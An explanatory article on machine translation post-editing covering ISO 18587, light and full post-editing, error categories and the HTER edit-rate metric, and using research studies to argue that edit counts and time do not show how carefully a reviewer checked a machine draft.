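# What Machine Translation Post-Editing Shows About Professionals Who Review Machine Drafts

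## Translators who correct machine drafts

Post-editing is the correction of a machine translation against the original document, which translators call the source text. The post-editor is usually a professional translator. The name dates from the early decades of machine translation, when someone edited the computer's output after, or "post", the automatic stage. Researchers have since recorded what post-editors change, how long they take and which errors they leave in. Physicians and lawyers now edit and sign drafts from language models, so these findings also bear on how much readers can tell from an edited, signed document about how carefully the signer checked it.

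In an invented example, a German hospital letter contains the sentence "Der Patient muss eventuell operiert werden," and the machine draft is "The patient will eventually need surgery." The German word *eventuell* looks like "eventually" but means "possibly", so the post-editor changes the sentence to "The patient may need surgery." A reader who knew no German would have had no reason to suspect an error, because the draft was good English.

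*How to deal with errors in machine translation* (O'Brien, 2022) breaks post-editing into steps. The post-editor has to understand both the source sentence and the draft, identify any errors, think of a way to fix them, and then make the change. Translators usually do this in software that presents the text in segments, most often one sentence at a time. The software may also offer sentences from a translation memory, a database of earlier human translations. A translator may adapt an old translation in one segment, translate the next without help, and post-edit the one after that. The document that reaches the client normally doesn't show how each sentence was first drafted.

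### Translation, post-editing and revision

A translator working from scratch sees the source text but no machine draft. The International Organization for Standardization's post-editing standard, ISO 18587, lists three texts in post-editing: the source text, the machine output and the final version. Revision is a separate job, which ISO (2017) defines as a bilingual examination of a translation against its source to judge whether the translation suits the agreed purpose. In a post-editing workflow, the reviser is a second professional who checks the post-editor's finished text.

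Specialists disagree about whether post-editing is revision or translation. O'Brien calls it fundamentally a revision task. Rico Pérez (2024), in *Re-thinking Machine Translation Post-Editing Guidelines*, sides with researchers who treat it as a kind of translation, arguing that machine output is only a set of suggestions and that the translator alone is responsible for the final text. The disagreement matters in practice because someone who revises a colleague's translation can assume that the colleague read the source text and understood most of it. A post-editor cannot assume this, because no person wrote the draft. Post-editors who treat the draft like a colleague's work will therefore trust it too much.

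### Light and full post-editing

Clients do not always want the same quality, and the trade distinguishes two levels of post-editing. ISO defines full post-editing as a process "to obtain a product comparable to a product obtained by human translation". Light post-editing aims for "a merely comprehensible text", without trying to reach that standard. The requirements in ISO 18587 apply to full post-editing, and an annex, included only for information, describes light post-editing.

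According to the ISO standard, the general purpose of post-editing is to check the draft's accuracy and comprehensibility, correct errors and make the text more readable. O'Brien lists more detailed objectives. The result must be comprehensible, match the content of the source text and meet the specifications of the company that sells the translation. To achieve this, the post-editor has to keep terminology consistent, follow the ordinary rules of syntax and spelling, format the text correctly and suit it to its readers. ISO also sets requirements for post-editors' competences and qualifications. Rico Pérez notes that full post-editing also requires using as much of the machine output as possible.

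Even light post-editing, the cheaper service, is typically supposed to convey the right meaning. TAUS, an industry group, published guidelines in 2010 that tell both light and full post-editors to get the meaning right and to make sure that nothing has been added or left out. The levels differ mainly in polish. A light post-editor leaves clumsy style alone, while a full post-editor also has to correct grammar, punctuation and formatting.

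In practice, light and full post-editing are hard to keep apart. O'Brien gives a draft sentence about language teaching with two errors, "could be training" for "could be trained" and "early learn settings" for "early learning settings". Fixing both takes so little effort that it would count as light post-editing, but the light guidelines would arguably require neither fix, since the meaning is clear, and the full guidelines would require both. Rico Pérez finds that translators struggle to tell essential changes from preferential ones, meaning edits to wording that was already acceptable, and that they drift into full post-editing whatever the client ordered. In Stasimioti and Sosoni's *Investigating post-editing* (2021), ten experienced and ten novice translators corrected Greek output from Google's neural system in 2018. The experienced translators were the ones who tended to overcorrect,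 although the instructions told everyone to keep as much of the draft as possible.

These rules make it hard to judge from the edits how careful a post-editor was. A post-editor who changes little may have skimmed the text or may have followed the instructions exactly. Heavy editing is also an unreliable sign of care, since some of the changes may be a matter of taste.

### From rule-based systems to language models

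The first machine translation systems were rule-based, applying dictionaries and grammar rules that linguists had written. Early assessments of post-editing were highly negative, as Moorkens recounts in *Eye-Tracking as a Measure of Cognitive Effort for Post-Editing of Machine Translation*, and by the 1980s only scattered organisations used it to produce finished texts. The drafts were often bizarre. In 1985, Emma Wagner complained of mistakes that not even a toddler or a foreign learner of the language would make. She also observed that translators were shocked to work "by correction rather than creation".

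Statistical systems replaced most of the rule-based ones from the 2000s on. They estimated the most likely wording from large collections of existing translations, and their output was good enough to make post-editing attractive for large volumes of text at low cost. In a 2016 survey that Moorkens cites, more than 80 percent of translation companies offered post-editing, but that figure doesn't measure how much of their work was post-edited.

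Neural systems, which learn translation with large artificial neural networks, reached the public around 2016, when Google began switching to them. They improved the overall quality of drafts, and especially their fluency. Their drafts are usually not visibly broken, as early rule-based drafts often were. Since late 2022 translators have also worked with large language models, which are general-purpose neural systems that can translate on request. Any account of a post-editing experiment should therefore state its date and the type of system used, because post-editors in 1995 and 2025 had quite different drafts to correct.

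In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), both companies and independent translators report using machine translation in more than half of their professional translation work. According to *The status of post-editing in the language industry*, the same survey's figures were just over 30 percent in 2023 and 40 percent in 2024. These are self-reports, mostly from freelancers and small European companies, and ELIS Research warns that the data reflect opinion and mood as well as fact. Still, the rise is steep enough that use is almost certainly growing.

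Most users of machine translation or language models evidently correct the output. Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025* puts the share who post-edit at 90 to 98 percent, counting any amount of editing, from a full check to a few commas. The evidence for 2026 is less precise. ATC (2026), the British association of translation companies, interviewed firms of various sizes and found that almost all now use AI, though to widely varying extents.

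ISO is also revising the standard. In 2017 it justified the post-editor's role by stating that no machine translation system produced output equal to human translation. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, put the draft revision out for public comment from September 11 to November 11, 2026. The draft's title replaces "machine translation output" with "non-human translation output", which explicitly brings in language models. Crossley's earlier account of the revision for ATC, *ISO 18587*, described a standard that keeps the light and full levels but lets the customer's specifications decide between them. The revised standard would also give more weight to risk assessment and add a clause on whether a text suits post-editing.

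### Kinds of error

An accuracy error is an error of meaning, in which the draft may mistranslate something, omit it, or add something the source text does not contain. "Will eventually need surgery" is a mistranslation, and dropping the sentence is an omission. A fluency error is a fault in the language of the translation, such as "The patient may needs surgery." A style error leaves meaning and grammar intact but reads awkwardly or strikes the wrong tone, as in "It may be the case that the patient will have need of surgery."

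The difference between fluency and accuracy errors matters most for how a post-editor can find them. An attentive reader can catch a fluency error without checking the source text. Some accuracy errors can be caught this way too. In one of O'Brien's examples, a cat protects her "pups", which a reader can tell should be "kittens". But many accuracy errors produce a sentence that is grammatical, plausible and wrong, and a post-editor can find these only by comparing the translation with the source text. Omissions are even harder to notice because they leave nothing on the page that looks odd.

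To count errors consistently, researchers and companies often use Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. This is a scheme in which trained readers compare a translation with its source text, mark each faulty stretch of words, and give each error a type and a severity. The main types include accuracy, fluency and style, along with terminology and local conventions such as date formats. The usual severity levels are these:

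- Minor: a reader notices the flaw, but it does not mislead or get in the way.
- Major: the error changes the meaning or makes part of the text hard to use.
- Critical: the error could cause real harm, for instance to someone's health or legal position, or makes the whole text unfit for its purpose.

Some versions add a neutral level for remarks that carry no penalty. A common set of weights gives 1 point to a minor error, 5 to a major one and 25 to a critical one, and the total is divided by the length of the text. Suppose a 200-word letter contains the surgery mistake, which the reader marks as major, and three minor flaws of style. It scores 5 + 3 = 8 points, or 4 per 100 words. A letter of the same length with eight misplaced commas would score the same. The two letters are very different for a patient, so an overall score is of little use for judging safety without separate counts of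 accuracy errors and severe errors. The score also depends on the reader's judgement at every step, and another reader might well call the surgery mistake critical.

### Kinds of effort

The German researcher Hans Krings, whose study of post-editing appeared in English in 2001, argued that the work takes three kinds of effort. Temporal effort is the time spent. Technical effort is the physical editing, meaning the deletions, insertions and moves that turn the draft into the final text. Cognitive effort is the thinking, which includes reading both texts, comparing their meaning and deciding what to do. Krings worked with much weaker systems than today's, and his participants edited on paper in front of a camera, but researchers still use his three categories.

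The first two kinds are fairly easy to measure. Researchers can time the work and use software to log every keystroke. They can also estimate technical effort afterwards from the draft and the final text alone, with measures such as HTER, which counts the fewest word-level edits needed to turn one into the other. Thinking is harder to record. Krings asked people to speak their thoughts aloud as they worked, but this disturbs the task, and his participants worked roughly 30 percent faster when they did not have to talk. Later researchers have looked at pauses in typing or used eye-tracking cameras to record where and for how long a person looks at the screen.

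Post-editors can also differ in one kind of effort but not in another. One may study a difficult source sentence for a minute, conclude that the draft is right, and change nothing. Another may accept the same draft at a glance. Neither makes any technical effort, and their finished sentences are the same. Moorkens reports Krings's finding that post-editing generally took more thought than translating from scratch, and took less only when the post-editors had no access to the source text. Part of the mental work of post-editing is comparing the draft with the source text, and a hurried editor can skip that comparison without leaving a gap in the document.

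### Drafts in medicine and law

Other professionals now do much the same work. Physicians edit machine-drafted notes of their consultations and machine-drafted replies to patients' messages, and lawyers edit machine-drafted briefs before they sign and file them. They too have source material to check the draft against, though it is less tidy than a translator's source text. Physicians have what the patient said and the medical record, and lawyers have the case file and the court decisions that the brief cites. Both can improve the wording of a fluent draft and sign it without going back to that material.

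Researchers have studied this problem in translation for much longer than in other fields, and it is unusually easy to study there. They can give one group a source text with a machine draft and another group the same text without one, then have trained readers mark the errors in both results. Because they also have the draft, they can separate errors the editor introduced from errors the editor left in. A patient who receives a reply or a judge who receives a brief has only the final text, so they can't make this distinction.

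## Measuring how much was changed with HTER

Human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER) is the count of word-level edits between a draft and its corrected version. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) proposed it as a way to grade translation systems, on the basis that a better system's output needs fewer corrections. HTER is unsuited to grading editors, even though anyone who has kept the draft can compute the score in seconds. One reason is how it counts edits.

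### Translation edit rate

HTER builds on a simpler measure called translation edit rate, or TER, which involves no editor. TER needs the machine's output and at least one reference, meaning a translation of the same text by a person. It is the smallest number of edits that would turn the output into a reference, divided by the average length of the references:

TER = number of edits ÷ average number of words in the references

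There are four kinds of edit:

- inserting a word
- deleting a word
- substituting one word for another
- shifting a run of neighbouring words to another place in the sentence

Each edit adds 1 to the count. A shift also adds 1, no matter how many words it moves or how far, a choice that Snover and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. Punctuation marks count as words, and a wrong capital letter counts as an edit.

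In the paper's example, the reference is "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times", and the machine's version is "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". Turning the machine's version into the reference takes one shift (moving "this week" after "denied"), two substitutions (changing "the Saudis" to "Saudi Arabia") and one insertion (adding "American"). That makes 4 edits against a reference of 13 words, or 31 percent.

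This score is harsh for a fluent sentence that is missing one word of its meaning. The other three edits only replace one acceptable wording with another. Snover and colleagues note that TER does not account for whether two wordings mean the same thing.

### The search for shifts

If shifts did not exist, finding the fewest edits would be a routine calculation. The software would work out the cheapest way to match each opening stretch of one sentence to each opening stretch of the other, and build up from there. Shifts make an exact answer too expensive to compute, because the possible combinations of moves multiply so quickly. Snover and colleagues therefore use an approximation:

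1. Compute the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the output into the reference.
2. Try the permitted shifts and find the one that lowers this number most.
3. Make that shift, add 1 to the edit count, and go back to step 2 with the new word order.
4. When no shift lowers the number any further, add the insertions, deletions and substitutions that remain.
5. If there are several references, repeat the whole procedure for each and keep the lowest count.

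In the Saudi Arabia example, the machine's sentence needs 6 edits if no words can be moved. Moving "this week" leaves 3 edits, and the move counts as one more, for a total of 4.

TER allows a shift only if the moved words exactly match the reference at their destination, and only if both places were mismatched before the shift. Snover and colleagues illustrate this with letters in place of words. The reference is "a b c d e f c" and the output is "a d e b c f". Without a shift, the output needs 4 edits. Moving "b c" to the left counts as one edit and inserting the final "c" as another, so the total is 2. The software also makes a shift that saves only one other edit. This leaves the total unchanged, but the words line up more sensibly, which often saves an edit later. Because the software always takes the best single shift available, it can miss a combination that needs fewer edits, so TER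 is a close estimate of the minimum.

### Targeted references

HTER uses a human editor to deal with the problem of acceptable wordings. The editor, who is fluent in the target language, changes the machine's output until it is fluent and means the same as the ordinary references. This edited version is called a targeted reference because it is made for that one output. Software then counts the edits between the output and the targeted reference. An editor of the Saudi Arabia sentence would need only to insert "American", which is 1 edit in 13 words, or 8 percent instead of 31.

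In ordinary post-editing, the translator's corrected version serves as the targeted reference. Nobody has to produce a separate one, which helps explain why the measure became so widely used.

The denominator of HTER has changed over time. Snover and colleagues divided by the length of the ordinary references and left out the edited version, because "crafty annotators" could otherwise lower their scores by writing long sentences. Cieri, Strassel and colleagues, in *Linguistic Resources in Support of Various Evaluation Metrics*, give an example about a military blockade in which the edited version is 5 edits away from the machine's. The ordinary reference has 11 words and punctuation marks, so they report 5/11, or 45 percent. Dividing by the 13 in the edited version would give 38 percent.

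Later researchers mostly divide by the length of the edited version, because translators' everyday work comes with no ordinary reference translation. The survey *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* (2024) defines HTER this way, which would give the blockade sentence a score of 38 percent. *Aya Dataset* (2024), a paper on a multilingual collection of prompts, interprets its scores the same way. Its HTER of 37.43 for Russian means that editors had to change about 37 percent of the words in the final text.

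### The 2006 experiment

To test HTER, Snover and colleagues took 100 Arabic sentences from a 2004 evaluation of translation systems. Each sentence already had four ordinary reference translations. They used the English output of two anonymous systems, one among the best in that evaluation and one among the weaker. Both were far behind today's neural systems.

Four native English speakers produced the targeted references, with two working on each output sentence. They took the meaning from the four reference translations, not from the Arabic. They needed 3 to 7 minutes per sentence to produce a good targeted reference.

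Snover and colleagues coached these annotators to make as few edits as possible. During training, the annotators learned which edits TER counts and compared techniques for lowering the score. Without this coaching, the researchers argue, annotators would do whatever took least effort, such as copying in one of the references, and the score would no longer measure how far the output was from a correct sentence.

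Other annotators then checked the targeted references for fluency and meaning without seeing the machine's output. They changed 0.63 words per sentence on average, nearly always to fix small mistakes such as a wrong tense or a verb that did not agree with its subject. Their corrections raised the average HTER, because the first annotators had typically erred in favour of the machine's wording. The coaching may have encouraged this. Still, the first annotators had no other task and spent several minutes on each sentence, and they missed mistakes that readers who had not seen the draft found.

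The edit rates below are averages over the two systems, in edits per 100 reference words.

| Kind of edit | TER, four ordinary references | HTER, one targeted reference |
|---|---|---|
| Insertions | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Deletions | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| Substitutions | 25.8 | 14.6 |
| Shifts | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Total | 49.6 | 33.5 |

Targeting cut the edit rate by a third. Substitutions fell most, presumably because annotators accepted synonyms that TER had counted as errors. In earlier pilot studies, with more experienced annotators, targeting cut the rate by half. It also widened the gap between the two systems, lowering the weaker one's edit rate from 53.2 to 39.7 and the better one's from 46.0 to 27.2.

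Snover and colleagues then compared the scores with the average of two judges' ratings for fluency and for faithfulness to the meaning. HTER correlated with these ratings at 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Ordinary TER reached 0.54, and BLEU, then the most widely used automatic score, reached 0.39. The two judges' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.48, so HTER, though just a count of word changes, agreed with their average more closely than they agreed with each other. Still, HTER accounted for only about 40 percent of the variation in the ratings.

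The annotators' mean scores also differed, at 29.9, 31.1, 31.5 and 36.4. They did not all edit the same sentences, so some of the difference may come from the sentences themselves. But the 6.5-point spread is about a fifth of the average score, and the annotators had all received the same coaching. Snover and colleagues acknowledge that HTER varies with the annotators' training, skill and effort.

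GALE, the American research programme that had introduced TER, did more to remove this variation. According to Cieri and colleagues, it used highly skilled editors, typically professional editors and proofreaders, and trained them with a skills test, a half-day session and a second test. Two of them edited each output independently, focusing on meaning. A further round of editing then focused on reducing the number of edits, and only the lowest-scoring version of each segment counted. This procedure makes sense for measuring a machine because it removes as much of the editor's influence as possible, whereas a translator's everyday HTER still includes all of that influence.

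### The 2016 reanalysis

Ten years later HTER was a standard substitute for human judgment of translation quality. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016), in *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?*, thought the evidence for using it this way was too weak. The original test had covered one language pair and only two systems, and these were at opposite ends of the quality range, which can inflate a correlation. The annotators had also been coached to minimise the edits that HTER counts, which favoured it over rival measures.

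They repeated the test in nine language pairs, using output from 131 systems entered in a 2013 competition, before neural translation. Online workers rated how well each translation conveyed the meaning of a reference, and each translation had 15 to 80 ratings after quality control. Volunteers corrected the translations without coaching or knowing the purpose of the study, but their instructions still asked for as few changes as possible.

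HTER's correlation with the ratings ranged from 0.54 for English into German to 0.78 for German into English, and it fell below 0.6 in three of the nine pairs. A version of BLEU computed against the same targeted references did significantly better in two pairs and showed no significant difference in the other seven. These results support the 2006 figure of 0.63 as a typical value, but not the claim that HTER outperforms rival metrics. Targeting the references clearly helped, since TER computed against ordinary references had correlations of only 0.04 to 0.51.

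Graham and colleagues also rescored a 2013 contest for software that predicts translation quality. The entry that came fifth when judged against the organisers' HTER scores came first when judged against human ratings. HTER and the ratings had a fairly strong correlation of 0.68 in those data, but that was not enough for HTER to give the right ranking.

The contest data also contained sentences with an HTER of zero whose human ratings ranged across the whole scale. Two of them had the same average rating, 43 out of 100, for different reasons. The Spanish draft of "Maybe we're more 'Mexican' than I thought" was ungrammatical, and the post-editor left it unchanged. This is a retained error, an error in the draft that is still in the text after the editor has finished. The system translated "A straightforward man" as "Un hombre sencillo", a good rendering that the post-editor rightly left alone,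 but raters marked it down because the reference they saw had "sincero" ("sincere").

### Why the score does not measure care

HTER compares the machine draft with the finished text, without using the source text. An error that the post-editor leaves in therefore adds nothing to the score. Every edit counts equally, whether it corrects the meaning or replaces one good word with another.

Suppose a German hospital letter reads "Der Patient darf nach der Operation nicht Auto fahren", meaning the patient must not drive after the operation. The machine drops the "nicht" and produces "The patient may drive after the operation." Four translators post-edit the machine's output. The scores use the newer denominator, the length of the finished sentence, and count the full stop as a word.

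| Translator | Finished sentence | Edits | HTER | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | The patient may drive after the operation. | 0 | 0% | wrong |
| Ben | The patient may drive after the surgery. | 1 | 12.5% | wrong |
| Clara | The patient may not drive after the operation. | 1 | 11% | right |
| David | The patient may not drive after the surgery. | 2 | 22% | right |

Ben swapped a synonym and left a dangerous error in the letter. Clara restored the "not" and scored slightly lower than Ben because her sentence is one word longer. They would tie with the 2006 denominator. HTER counts only the net difference between two texts, so if the draft had been correct, a careful translator could have tried three other wordings, gone back to the original, and still scored zero, like Anna.

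*MLQE-PE* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) contains similar cases in real data, with both professional ratings and post-edits for the output of neural systems. One Chinese draft had a man in a cage rubbing a rusted pub instead of the rusted bars. Raters gave it 33 out of 100, yet the fix was small and the HTER was 0.33. Another Chinese draft was literal but preserved the meaning, and raters gave it 73. The post-editor rewrote it completely, for an HTER of 1.00.

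HTER and the quality ratings broadly agreed when averaged over a whole language pair. German drafts had the best ratings and the least editing, and drafts from Nepali had the worst ratings and the most. For single sentences, the correlation ranged from −0.76 for Romanian into English to −0.14 for English into Japanese. It is negative because more editing should go with lower quality. HTER is therefore a reasonable summary of thousands of sentences but a poor guide to any one of them, and a signed letter or brief is closer to a single sentence than to thousands.

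Unlike the 2006 annotators, working translators have not learned to make the fewest possible edits, and many of their edits are preferential. In *Confident but Wrong*, Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied professional corrections of Google Translate output from English into Sinhala, where the post-editors could improve style but did not have to. They used a language model to sort 200 corrected literary sentences by type of edit, and three native speakers checked a sample of the labels. The changes were purely stylistic in 49.5 percent of the sentences. Punctuation and spelling fixes dominated in the news texts.

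Some editing may have little to do with whether a person or a machine translated the draft. Fischer and Läubli (2020), in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, asked ten in-house translators at an insurance company to post-edit documents and told them a machine had translated everything. Professional translators had actually translated half of the segments, and a neural system trained on the company's own texts had translated the rest. The translators' instructions were to correct spelling and grammar but leave style alone.

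| Translation from German | HTER, professional's segments | HTER, machine's segments |
|---|---|---|
| Into English | 2.22 | 4.71 |
| Into French | 7.42 | 7.99 |
| Into Italian | 3.67 | 3.81 |

In French and Italian, the translators changed their colleagues' work almost as much as the machine's. Mixing the two kinds of segment may have caused some of these edits, since the professional and the machine sometimes used different terms for the same thing and the translators made them match. Even so, a client could not have told from an HTER of 4 on an Italian text whether the draft came from a person or a machine.

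The clearest evidence against treating HTER as a measure of care comes from Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*. They had two groups correct French translations that three commercial neural systems had produced from research abstracts about language technology. One group was four translators and linguists, some of them students or professors. The other was 16 specialists in the subject, whom the researchers encouraged to work on their own papers. The translators' average HTER was 8.0, more than ten points below the specialists'.

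Minder and colleagues then marked errors in the 24 abstracts that both groups had edited. They counted roughly 355 errors in the drafts, of which the specialists left 68 untouched and the translators left 131. On a quality scale that runs up to 100, the drafts averaged 62, the specialists' versions 87 and the translators' versions 78. The translators' HTER was low even though the drafts needed substantial correction.

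The translators were not necessarily careless. Minder and colleagues suggest that they may have been following the usual rule of making only necessary changes, or that they lacked the knowledge to spot wrong technical terms. The study also had only four translators, and many of the specialists already knew what their texts meant because they had written them. The specialists checked better, but part of their higher score was a matter of taste. They made 99 acceptable changes to wording that was already correct, while the translators made 49.

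HTER could still help someone who has separate evidence about the draft. If trained readers have found 30 errors in a draft and the post-editor changed only two words, the low score shows that most of the errors remain. But that conclusion depends mostly on the readers' error marks, and once someone has those, it is simpler to count how many of the 30 errors are left. Researchers have also developed schemes that sort edits into necessary, preferential and harmful ones, which the section on the errors that post-editors notice describes.

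### How researchers use HTER now

WMT, the annual conference on machine translation, runs contests for software that estimates how good a translation is. In WMT's *Shared Task* (2013), HTER replaced translators' ratings of effort on a scale from 1 to 5 as a measure of quality. It was still the main score in WMT's *Shared Task* of 2018, but by then neural systems were producing drafts in which, for some language pairs, about half of the sentences needed no editing. The organisers removed most of these sentences so that the contest would not consist largely of zeros. As drafts improve, careful and inattentive reviewers will more often both score zero.

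By 2025 WMT had switched to having people mark errors. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which annotators marked the faulty parts of each translation. For most language pairs they also gave a score from 0 to 100, and for two they used MQM. WMT still used the edit rate only in a contest for software that corrects translations, where it divided the gain in quality by the amount of editing to find which programs improved a text with the fewest changes (WMT, 2025).

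The 2026 contest included a new task, to pick out segments that need no correction. WMT (2026) counts a segment as free of errors only if the human annotators marked no error in it and gave it at least 85 points. This definition does not use HTER, although HTER seems suited to the task because a segment that a post-editor left alone has a score of zero.

HTER is still a common measure of labour. *Time Is Effort* (2025), a paper on tools that correct grammar, classes it as technical effort. *DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022) used it alongside editing time to compare how much work 18 professionals needed to correct neural drafts in six languages. In the Aya data, editors changed 86.5 percent of the Russian prompts and 84.5 percent of the French ones, but the HTER was 37.43 for Russian and 5.56 for French. The Russian drafts evidently needed far more rewriting, which the share of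 edited prompts doesn't show.

HTER is also used outside translation. *Fine-tuning with HED-IT* (Occhipinti, Marchi and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Italian dialogues that ChatGPT had written or rewritten and two annotators had then edited. *CATCH-ME if you RAG* (2026) reports an HTER of 0.508 for edited English dialogues that answer hate speech and misinformation, and treats anything over 0.4 as heavy editing. The section on physicians' replies to patients covers edit measures applied to clinicians' drafts.

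Scores from different studies are not always comparable. Occhipinti and colleagues did not use the shift operation, so moving a phrase could count as several edits instead of one. WMT capped its scores at 1, while the original formula has no upper limit. Because of these choices and the two different denominators, the same edits can get scores that differ by several points.

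## Time and effort in post-editing and in translating from scratch

Clients order post-editing mainly because they expect it to be faster than translating from scratch. In most controlled trials it is, but the time saved ranges from almost nothing to more than half, depending on the language, the translation system, the text and the person. Because of this variation, it is hard to judge how carefully a translator worked from the hours billed.

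Researchers report the saving from post-editing either as a gain in productivity or as a cut in time, and the two are easy to confuse. A translator who goes from 10 words a minute to 20 is 100 percent more productive but needs 50 percent less time for the same text. In Plitt and Masselot's 2010 test at the software company Autodesk, post-editing raised productivity by 74 percent on average. Stasimioti and Sosoni, in *Translation vs Post-editing of NMT Output*, correctly convert this into a 43 percent cut in time, but Green, Heer and Manning (2013), in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, give the cut in time as 74 percent.

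### A trial in three languages

Early evidence on speed was mixed. In Krings's experiments of 1989–90, post-editing was 7 percent faster than translating from scratch on paper but 20 percent slower on a computer screen. Companies later announced large savings, such as 22 to 51 percent in a small test at Adobe, but they did not check whether chance could explain the results. Other trials had very few translators or did not separate the effect of the draft from the difficulty of the sentences.

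Green and colleagues designed their trial to avoid these problems. They hired 48 translators through an online marketplace, 16 each for Arabic, French and German. The texts were 27 sentences from English Wikipedia paragraphs on the 1896 Olympics, the flag of Japan, schizophrenia, and the idea that monkeys at typewriters would eventually write something intelligible. Each translator translated all 27 sentences, some starting from an empty text box and the rest from a Google Translate suggestion, which in March 2012 came from a statistical system. The researchers assigned the suggestions at random and collected both kinds of translation for every sentence. Translators could edit a suggestion, delete it or submit it unchanged. They could not return to a sentence after submitting it, and the interface submitted whatever was in the box after three minutes without a keystroke.

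To measure quality, the researchers paid online workers to compare pairs of translations of each sentence and pick the better one in each pair. Three workers judged each pair, and they could see the English sentence and a reference translation.

Post-editing was significantly faster than translating from scratch in all three languages, although the paper gives no average percentage. Non-expert raters choosing between single sentences also judged the post-edited translations significantly better in all three, with the weakest effect in German. The trial did not count accuracy errors, and a rater may prefer a smooth sentence that has lost a detail.

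In French and German, the translations that took longer tended to rank lower, probably because hard sentences take longer and may still come out badly.

Green and colleagues also measured how close the finished translations were to the machine's suggestions by counting the insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps that separated them. They included translations by people who had never seen the suggestions, which show how much a translator's wording would resemble the machine's anyway. The post-edited sentences were significantly closer to the suggestions in every language, which is evidence of priming, the pull of a draft's wording that the next section examines. The post-edited sentences still differed from both the raw suggestions and the unaided translations, and several translators reported pasting the suggestion elsewhere and using only parts of it.

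### Six languages and two neural systems

The DivEMT experiment of Sarti and colleagues repeated the comparison with neural systems and a wider range of languages. Its 18 professionals, three for each language, translated short English passages from news, travel and textbook sites into Arabic, Dutch, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian or Vietnamese. For each passage, one of the three translated from scratch, another post-edited a draft from Google Translate as of October 2021, and the third post-edited a draft from mBART-50, a weaker open-source system. The roles rotated from passage to passage. The translators did not know that there were two systems, and they were told to produce publishable quality in every condition.

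The table gives the median speed in English words per minute and the median gain over translating from scratch. The researchers calculated the two medians separately, so the gains cannot be calculated exactly from the speeds.

| Target language | From scratch | Google draft | Gain | mBART-50 draft | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 13.1 | 21.7 | 84% | 16.3 | 10% |
| Dutch | 13.6 | 28.7 | 119% | 21.7 | 61% |
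| Italian | 8.8 | 18.6 | 96% | 15.6 | 95% |
| Turkish | 17.9 | 25.5 | 34% | 21.0 | 12% |
| Ukrainian | 8.0 | 12.3 | 71% | 9.8 | 14% |
| Vietnamese | 10.2 | 13.0 | 32% | 11.1 | 23% |

Post-editing was faster than translating from scratch in every language with both systems. The largest time saving was about 54 percent, for Dutch with Google drafts, and the smallest was about 9 percent, for Arabic with mBART-50 drafts. In Arabic and Ukrainian, the saving was large with one system and marginal with the other, while in Italian it was almost the same with both.

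With mBART-50, the largest gains were in Dutch and Italian, which are related to English and have fairly simple word forms. Ukrainian is also related to English, but its words change form much more. Sarti and colleagues do not claim that these features cause the differences, and with only three translators per language, the results also depend on who the translators were. Turkish was the fastest language even without a draft, so some of the Turkish translators may simply have been quick.

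HTER was lower with Google drafts than with mBART-50 drafts in all six languages. With Google drafts, it was highest for Ukrainian, second highest for Vietnamese, and fairly low for Arabic, Dutch, Italian and Turkish. With mBART-50 drafts, it was again highest for Ukrainian, by a wide margin, followed by Vietnamese, Arabic and Turkish, and lowest for Dutch and Italian.

The share of sentences that translators left unedited varied even more. With Google drafts, it was roughly 25 percent in Dutch and Italian but only about 3 percent in Ukrainian and Vietnamese. Leaving a quarter of the sentences untouched would therefore be ordinary in Dutch but unusual in Ukrainian. Judging a translator's care by the number of untouched sentences requires knowing what is normal for that language and system.

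Translators generally gained more speed in languages where they edited less, as measured by HTER, but there were exceptions. Ukrainian translators edited Google's drafts the most and still gained 71 percent in speed, while Turkish translators edited little and gained 34 percent.

Sarti and colleagues did not assess the quality of the finished translations, so some of the speed gains could have come from translators not looking for errors. The 2013 trial is stronger on this point, but it used much weaker drafts.

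### What edit counts miss

*Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact on Post-editing Effort* (Daems and colleagues, 2017) examines which errors cause which kinds of effort. The study used eye tracking and keystroke logging to record 13 professional translators and 10 master's students as they post-edited Dutch machine translations of English newspaper articles. The drafts came from Google Translate in January 2014, when it was still a statistical system.

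Two of the researchers had marked the errors in the drafts beforehand. They first read only the Dutch to find problems with the text itself, then checked it against the English to find errors of meaning. Of the 63 draft sentences, 60 had at least one error. The researchers found 201 errors from the Dutch alone and another 86 by comparing it with the English. They gave each error a weight from 0 to 4 and tested which types of error predicted each measure of effort across 721 post-edited sentences.

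More errors meant more time, more editing and more fixations, which are the moments when the eye rests on one spot. But the types of error that mattered differed from one measure to the next:

| Measure | Error types that predicted it |
|---|---|
| HTER | Grammatical agreement, spelling, shifts of meaning |
| Time per word | Lack of coherence |
| Average length of a fixation | Shifts of meaning |
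| Number of bursts of typing | Grammar |
| Average pause, relative to time per word | Sentence structure, lack of coherence |

Agreement and spelling errors predicted only HTER. They need visible corrections but apparently little extra thought. Coherence problems, where the text does not make sense as a whole, had the strongest effect on time but did not predict HTER.

Two corrections can each count as one edit in HTER but take different amounts of effort. Suppose a draft letter contains the phrase "the nurses was". Any fluent reader can change it to "the nurses were" at once. Now suppose the letter says a patient went home on Monday and had the operation on Tuesday. The post-editor has to reread both sentences and check the source text to work out which day is wrong, and may then change only one word.

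Keystroke counts are a weak measure of the mental effort of post-editing. A 2012 study by Koponen and others, cited by Daems and colleagues, found that sentences with more mentally demanding errors took longer to correct, but that the number of keystrokes depended more on the person than on the type of error.

HTER was still of some use in the Dutch data, because shifts of meaning predicted both HTER and fixation length. The results for single error types rest on a small set of drafts, in which some types occurred only about ten times. The broader finding, that the measures responded to different things, is more secure because all of them came from the same people correcting the same sentences. It probably matters more now than in 2014, because neural drafts have far fewer errors of agreement and spelling, so a larger share of the work takes thought but changes few words.

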